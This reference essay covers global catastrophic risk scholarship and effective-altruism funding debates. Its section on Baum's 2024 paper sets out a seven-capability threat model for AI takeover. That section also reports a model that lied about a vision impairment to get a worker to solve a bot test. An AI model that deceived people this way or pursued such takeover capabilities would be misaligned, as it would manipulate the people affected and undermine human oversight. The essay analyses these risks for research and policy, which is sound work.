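The risk of war can change a decision about the climate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose climate change alone has a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation, and geoengineering removes this chance entirely. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a collapse big enough to stop the injections, and that survivors never recover in 4% of cases without geoengineering and 10% with it. The total risk is then 0.2% + 5% × 4% = 0.4% without geoengineering and 5% × 10% = 0.5% with it, so the world should not use it. If the chance of collapse is only 2.5%, the totals are 0.3% and 0.25%, and the world should use it. Making this choice therefore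 requires knowledge of nuclear war as well as climate science.

In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2024) later treated the same technology as a case study in the harm that interventions against climate change could cause. So Baum and Kemp look for the same kind of danger, even though Baum's paper rests on an ethics that Kemp criticises.

### Appealing to what people already care about

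Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, called the argument for protecting the far future "sound" but asked how often anyone needs it. Many people don't accept it. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved in the future at 8% a year, which makes one life today worth about 2,200 lives a century from now.

Baum argues that nearly all the identified catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them also helps people alive today. He also borrows the idea of "co-benefits", or benefits unrelated to the main goal, from climate policy. For example, energy-efficient buildings save their owners money, and better public health systems help against outbreaks of every size. He takes "mainstreaming", or building protection into things people already do, from disaster management. He concludes that people could probably reduce a large majority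 of the total risk without mentioning the far future. He bases this judgement on a survey of risks and remedies and gives no figures for it.

The exceptions are measures that demand a large sacrifice. One of Baum's examples is giving up a technology such as AI, which he thought only concern for the far future might sometimes justify.

Cremer and Kemp object to letting a few people's values guide decisions that affect everybody. Baum's strategy partly answers this objection, because people can support a better hospital system without adopting his values. But whoever chooses which measures to promote still has the far future in mind. Baum is open about this: "The far future does not care why people acted to help it".

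In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) took the same approach to a dispute over AI. "Presentists" wanted to focus on existing harms, such as racial bias in software that courts use to assess criminals, while "futurists" wanted to focus on AI that could transform or end civilisation. Baum pointed out that both sides can start from a belief in equality. People who think all lives matter equally will oppose racial bias, but they may also count future lives equally, and then the future seems to outweigh everything else.

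Baum thought it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its own sake from people who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society could work together on professional norms, on technical methods that make any AI system more beneficial, and on policy for all AI. He expected that emphasising near-term AI would often help, because researchers and officials were more interested in it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's executive director, also called the division between presentists and futurists a mistake. Baum's proposal works best where one measure serves both groups. It is less helpful to a funder who must choose between a study of biased software and a study of AI takeover.

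### How good the numbers can be

Baum continued to estimate probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...*, had reviewed 67 published claims about how probable such catastrophes are, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method by its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and its usefulness for policy. No method was best by every criterion. Two estimates of the pandemic risk from influenza research differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though they used the same simple model. Beard, Rowe and Fox also found that the field often relied on poor estimates when better ones existed, which supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint about weak methods.

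Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that the best methods are also the hardest to use, so better estimates will generally take more work. He also divided the probability of an existential catastrophe into two factors:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

For nuclear war, P₁ is the chance that the war happens, and P₂ is the chance that it then causes the collapse of civilisation or worse. Conventional risk analysis can help with P₁, but estimating P₂ requires studying how survivors would cope. A reader who summarised the paper on the EA Forum added that nobody knows how many deaths would prevent a recovery, and that even the death of 99% of people might not.

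Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but argued that the field could easily improve on both. The two positions are compatible because researchers who are using a method badly can improve with little effort before they face the trade-off. Baum also argued that decisions only sometimes need a probability, which matters for his work on AI because he ended up not giving one.

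### Seven characteristics of an AI that could take over

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked whether the systems behind chatbots could take control of the world and use it with catastrophic results. He summed up the risk, R, in a formula:

R = PT(C1…C6) × PK(C7)

PT is the probability that a system is able to take over, which depends on six capabilities. PK is the probability that a system with this ability would cause a takeover catastrophe, which depends on its goals. Baum based the six capabilities on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warned that they may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He compared each characteristic with the models of the time:

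- C1, intelligence amplification (increasing one's own cognitive abilities): models could generate data that made them better at narrow tasks, but people still drove the leading research.
- C2, strategizing (planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents): GPT-4 struggled even to write sentences that still made sense with the words in reverse order.
- C3, social manipulation: one model reportedly claimed to have a vision impairment so that a worker would solve a test designed to keep robots out. But models also made things up and missed the point.
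- C4, hacking: models were useful tools for human hackers but did not run operations by themselves.
- C5, technology research: models helped scientists but sometimes fabricated science.
- C6, economic productivity: models made workers more productive, while the companies that built them lost money.
- C7, dangerous goals: the evidence pointed both ways.

Baum judged PT to be low, perhaps very low, and strategizing was the models' most prominent weakness. According to his website, the models fell short on all seven characteristics, but the paper leaves the seventh open. A system built to predict text might seize the world's computers to predict better. Or it might have no notion of a world beyond its text, in which case it probably couldn't take over.

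Baum was less sure about future models, partly because Cremer had found AI experts divided over the limits of deep learning, the technique behind language models. He cites that study but not *Democratising Risk*. He recommended watching the seven characteristics for warning signs, but doubted that the models of 2024 justified extreme measures such as a worldwide moratorium backed by airstrikes on data centres, which could raise the risk of nuclear war.

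His findings describe models that are now more than two years old. The following comparison with 2026 is this reference's own, not Baum's.

Baum discounted the models' hacking and research partly because people were using them as tools. People have since built agents out of language models, so this reason is weaker than it was in 2024.

Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned about intelligence amplification if existing models did most of the leading work on new ones. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

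The evidence on AI's ability to strategize is mixed. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is much harder than reversing sentences. But these tasks rarely involve an intelligent opponent, and taking over the world would require planning against many. AI is also far from being able to run the whole economy without people.

Better capabilities also make the seventh characteristic matter more. In Baum's formula, a low PT keeps R low whatever goals a system has. As PT rises, safety depends increasingly on PK, the term Baum could not settle.

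Some of the gaps Baum found have therefore narrowed, though they haven't clearly closed. By his own reasoning, significant changes of this kind could justify stronger measures than he favoured in 2024. But his framework sets no threshold, so a government can't use it to decide when to act or how far to go.

Baum has remained fairly sceptical about AI takeover. In *Parsing AI risk in early 2025* (April 2025), he drew on the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", or rules of thumb with no deeper understanding. *AI risk and strategy, early 2026* (April 2026) documents mixed progress and sets out a strategy for a difficult political climate in the United States. *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance* (July 2026) covers recent security incidents and the policy response. In his July 2026 letter, Baum still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, with "some worrying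 uncertainty".

### From advising officials to organising citizens

Since 2025 Baum has also published a series of GCRI articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk. He began the series because he feared that the 2024 American election and the new Trump administration had increased both the danger to democracy and the risk of catastrophe. He came to think that many of the problems began around the 1970s, when American political culture became more individualistic and more tolerant of inequality, and fewer people took part in civic life. Later articles cover government procedure, political corruption, and how policy campaigns have fared with and without much citizen participation.

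The research led him to criticise his own career. In 2015 he had told effective altruists that he was proudest of GCRI's engagement with the United Nations and Washington think tanks, and advised them to build relationships with decision-makers. In the 2026 letter he writes that experts like him have mostly given neutral advice straight to officials, which "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves nobody with the political strength to push back when those officials go wrong. He now wants experts to help organise and mobilise citizens. His examples are the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War, and the climate advocates of the 2010s, who succeeded only after they turned from insiders to the grassroots.

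This brings Baum closer to Cremer and Kemp, but they want citizens to deliberate and approve policies, while he wants citizens to fight for policies that experts can help to choose. He welcomes public opposition to data centres because it is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business. Such opposition could slow AI down without any appeal to the far future, which fits Baum's general 2015 argument better than his example of giving up a technology does. But he calls opposition to nuclear power harmful because he thinks it rests on misperceptions of risk. He still relies on expert analysis to tell a good campaign from a bad one, whereas Cremer and Kemp would put such questions to an assembly.

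## How effective altruists and their funders responded

Cremer and Kemp wanted more people to have a say in how humanity handles existential risk, and they came to see the treatment of their own paper as an example of why this was needed. In an accompanying forum post, they called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. They published the 28th version, after more than 20 people had reviewed drafts. They had sought out about half of these reviewers as likely sceptics. According to the post, some people, often senior scholars in the field, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that it would offend funders. These people said in private that critics of the movement's central figures might not get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy, the movement's dominant funder.

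This account comes from the authors themselves, who did not name the scholars and wrote that they did not know whether the fear was justified. They thought it harmful either way, which is fair, since a false rumour about a funder can silence people as effectively as a true one. But a funder can correct a false rumour by publicly denying it, and several soon did.

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the movement, replied that it pained him to hear what the two had gone through. He had only skimmed the paper but offered to fund or otherwise help anyone who wanted to do in-depth critical work on effective altruism or longtermism. Another funder promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes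 grants from pooled donations, also wanted to pay for critiques.

Other commenters doubted the account. One, Rubi, asked what "tried to prevent" had meant in practice, whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and whether any of the criticised authors had retaliated. Rubi thought the paper had provoked hostility mainly because it asserted too much and answered too few objections. At least one reviewer had similar complaints. According to Cremer, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of CSER called the paper polemical several times and advised the authors both to narrow it and to widen it. Some reviewers may therefore have disliked the paper for ordinary academic reasons, while others worried about funding.

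Another commenter pointed out that Émile Torres, a harsh public critic of longtermism, had worked on an early draft. Cremer, writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, confirmed this. She said that she and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and partly because effective altruists tended to dismiss anything with Torres's name on it. She added that the people in her story had not known about Torres's involvement. If so, it cannot explain their reaction. She also wrote that since publication effective altruists had "so far been kind towards me".

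Later in the thread, Rubi argued that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding, and others replied that funders cannot easily tell bad work from work they disagree with. One commenter thought that having more funders would help, because several independent rejections are better evidence of poor work than one. If five funders each wrongly reject good projects half the time and judge independently, all five will reject a good project only about 3% of the time. If four of them copy the first, all five will reject it half the time. But the commenter added that if funders disagree too much, some will fund work that others consider dangerous.

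### Who should decide where the money goes

Cremer took the funders at their word and sent them a list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*, to which Kemp had contributed comments. She was fairly sure about these:

- whistleblowers should get legal, financial and social support;
- every institution should list its sources of funding, and grantmakers should report conflicts of interest in detail;
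- within five years, each institution should halve its reliance on EA money, so that it has to convince outsiders that its work is good;
- within five years, effective altruists should make funding decisions collectively.

The last proposal on Cremer's first list would begin with experiments. Groups would use different procedures to distribute small amounts of money in a safe cause area. Each procedure would include a public deliberation followed by a vote, with subject experts taking part. Meanwhile, random samples of effective altruists would evaluate the decisions of an existing grant committee. Cremer was less sure about her second list, which included a "counter foundation" to investigate EA and other philanthropic institutions.

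The main objection is the title of a forum post, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The post argues that donors who take a community's advice on some questions do not owe it control of their fortune. If Moskovitz refused to hand it over, organisations could only threaten to reject his grants, which would risk their employees' livelihoods and deter new donors. The post also asks whether votes would go to people who have read certain books, attended conferences or worked for an EA organisation, and doubts that a lottery would pick better grantmakers than Open Philanthropy's own leaders.

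A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which pays its staff 30% less than they could earn in industry, argued that many effective altruists had a claim to some of the funds because they had given up lucrative careers on the understanding that others would earn the money and the two groups would share control of it. Even this commenter wanted to divide control according to people's past impact, which would be far from democratic. Others answered that nobody had made such a deal, and that people who took these jobs could expect only that funders would pay for good work.

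The objection is convincing against any demand that donors surrender their money, but weak against Cremer's experiments, which need only one willing donor and a small amount of money. The post itself accepts more community input at EA Funds. Cremer also has an argument that does not depend on who owns the money. She wrote that effective altruists say they analyse risks on behalf of everyone, so outsiders may ask who gets to influence funding and why. But that argument supports a broader change than her own proposal. If the movement's values are unrepresentative, a random sample of its members will mostly share them, so collective decisions will fix the problem only if people outside the movement take part. Cremer allowed for this in some decisions.

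### After the collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism, and a court later convicted him of fraud. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay for Vox, Cremer (2023) recalled saying on a podcast the previous May that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She called for a humbler and more decentralised movement.

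The essay also described a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which coordinates the movement, that somebody had leaked to Cremer in 2019. The draft set out a score for people who attended CEA's conferences. Those working on global poverty or climate change scored low, and those working on AI or for EA organisations scored highest. IQ earned points only above 120. The person behind the score told Cremer that CEA had dropped it. In a forum discussion that Griffes (2023) opened under the essay's title, one commenter compared the draft to the databases in which most charities rank potential donors. That may excuse keeping scores, but it doesn't explain the low marks for work on poverty and climate change. The draft shows that some people in leadership positions considered steering attention towards AI, but not that CEA ever did so by this method.

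Cremer thought it ironic that people obsessed with unlikely disasters had failed to foresee one so close to them, the collapse of FTX. Jan Kulveit replied that investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank had missed it too, despite having far more money at stake and far more financial expertise. Milan Griffes answered that those investors had been in a hurry to close deals, whereas prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and knew FTX's staff well. Kulveit is right about the typical grant recipient, who had no way of auditing an exchange, but Griffes has a point about the few leaders who knew Bankman-Fried personally. Cremer claimed only that her reforms might have lowered the risk, for example by encouraging someone to speak up. She also said she had been glad to see FTX become one of the first to try re-granting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to hand out.

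In January 2023 a group of anonymous effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a long forum post that adopted many of Cremer's ideas. They wanted smaller, independent funding bodies within three years and collective funding decisions within five. They argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as technical corrections in its own vocabulary, but resists "deep" criticism of its leaders and basic assumptions. They believed the funders who promised tolerance were sincere. But an applicant with a heretical idea still depends on a few grantmakers who know one another, so it is safest to keep quiet.

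One reader asked for a single good critique that the movement had neglected. The post already contained an example, an essay about the dangers of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Bankman-Fried. It had been entered under a pseudonym in the movement's own contest for criticism and won nothing. It is a good example, but one essay cannot show how often the movement neglects good critiques. The anonymous writers pointed out that silenced criticism leaves little evidence behind, but this also makes their claim hard to test.

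Cremer had meanwhile followed up with MacAskill about her list. According to her, they met, she sent him further steps for testing decentralised funding, and he said he was busy and would pass them to his team, but she never heard back.

Effective altruists did consider reforms in 2023. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) describes about two person-months of work, in which Julia Wise of CEA interviewed some 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly all the forum's recent posts on the subject. The three found few reforms that were clearly worthwhile, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a given reform would do good or harm. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly beneficial but harder to bring about. *2023 project on reforms in EA* lists their practical results, which include advice for boards, model conflict-of-interest policies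 for grantmakers and a guide to whistleblowing.

The largest changes came at Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects. Zach Robinson, chief executive of the American charity, described them in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The charities strengthened whistleblower protection, formalised conflict-of-interest reporting and began background checks on large donors. Every board member from before the collapse left. The boards then decided to turn the projects into separate organisations and close the charities. An outside investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.

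Effective altruists still disagree about how significant these changes are. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership...* objects to leaders presenting board turnover as institutional reform, since one departing member, Kagan, had resigned because she thought reform was lacking. Effective Ventures adopted much of what Cremer had listed on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest, but these are, as she had said, ordinary safeguards that any large charity might have. Neither Effective Ventures nor the reform project handed grant decisions to a collective.

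### Statements on pluralism

Other critics focused on the academic field. In May 2023 FHI and CSER held a four-day workshop on pluralism, meaning the use of several methods, disciplines and value systems with none as the default. Eighteen participants then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023). They argued that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to justify a single approach, so the field should pursue several. They added that disagreement can produce new ideas, that reducing risk often takes political coalitions, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right. They wanted more anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, more people from outside the United States and northern Europe, and the power to support research shared more widely. They accepted that this would cost money, cause conflict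 and make it harder to agree on priorities.

The signatories included Anders Sandberg of FHI as well as Thorstad, the critic of longtermist arithmetic, so the protest came not only from outsiders. GCRI published its own *Statement on Pluralism in the Field of Global Catastrophic Risk*, which supports considering a range of views. CSER (2024) published a third statement in March of that year, signed by Kemp, Ord, Tallinn and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It recalls that eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, that others warned of human "degeneration", and that the resulting campaigns did terrible harm. It says that scientists should identify threats, but everyone "must have a say in how society responds".

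That is close to the central demand of "Democratising Risk", and Ord, one of the paper's main targets, was among the signatories. But they did not specify how everyone would get a say, and they could agree on the principle without changing any grants.

Commenters on the 2023 statement complained about the same vagueness. One wanted lists of what the field should add and what it should continue to leave out. Halstead went further and said that appeals to diversity on the forum were really attempts to merge effective altruism into left-wing movements such as Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group. He asked why, if differences are a strength, effective altruists shouldn't recruit more Trump supporters, or people who want China to invade Taiwan. He later argued that effective altruists make up less than 1% of those trying to do good, so making them more like the rest would reduce diversity.

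Gideon Futerman, the statement's principal author, replied that the statement concerned the whole field and asked effective altruists to take part in it, not to give way to something else. Futerman pointed to the range of views among the signatories, and to studies such as "Governing Boring Apocalypses", which had nothing to do with protest. Futerman conceded that a community has to exclude some people, such as racists and homophobes, but trusted a more diverse field to negotiate over time whom to exclude.

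Halstead is right that "differences are a strength" cannot be true of all differences. The statement's case for hedging suggests a better rule: add approaches that can be tested against evidence and whose mistakes are likely to differ from those the field makes now. An archaeologist who studies collapsed states would qualify on a question about recovery, but an opinion about Taiwan would not. Another commenter, describing CSER's internal discussions, said that the activist outlook outsiders associate with the centre is often a minority view there, but that its supporters are louder than the other dissenters and crowd them out. A pluralist field would need some way to hear those quieter dissenters.

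### Where the money went

Funders decided what most scholars could afford to study, regardless of what those scholars signed. In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp counted Open Philanthropy's grants up to December 2021 and found $196 million for AI risks (59% of the total), $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) contains more recent figures.

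| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 2.0 |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |

The first row adds up several years, and the categories may not match exactly, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. In 2026 the funder expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity had received more than $150 million so far that year. For comparison, GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly help the global poor, announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026.

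The critique did not persuade the largest funder to spend relatively less on AI. Other organisations also increased their focus on AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because it thought AGI might arrive by 2030.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, gives a similar reason: "The world is not ready for transformative AI." It adds that nobody has taken responsibility for some of the critical problems. Neither reason depends on strong longtermism, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so a funder with quite different values might well have raised its spending on AI safety too. But urgency alone doesn't show that the next million dollars will do more good in AI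 safety than in research on volcanoes or food supplies, which is the comparison the critics wanted.

Funding has become a little less concentrated. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation more than doubled the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, to over $200 million. More donors are now involved, but the same staff advise them. *AI safety funder bulletin* also describes smaller funders, including a training organisation that began making grants in 2026. Its author could total only Coefficient Giving's public grants and did not know the value of the private ones, so Cremer's request for openness has not been fully met.

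She had also wanted organisations to depend less on technology billionaires. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that the next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Some of the existing money pays for scrutiny of the industry. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that has a $36 million grant and investigated rogue agents at OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) wrote that Anthropic had since listed its shares, and suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also had much of their wealth in AI.

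Donors like these may be sincere about the danger, but they gain when the companies they worry about do well, which makes Cremer's proposal for detailed conflict-of-interest reports more important than it was in 2021. Chen also asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. One person consulted thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. But anyone who relied on the same donors to study pandemics or nuclear war would still need the money, because those dangers would be as great as before.
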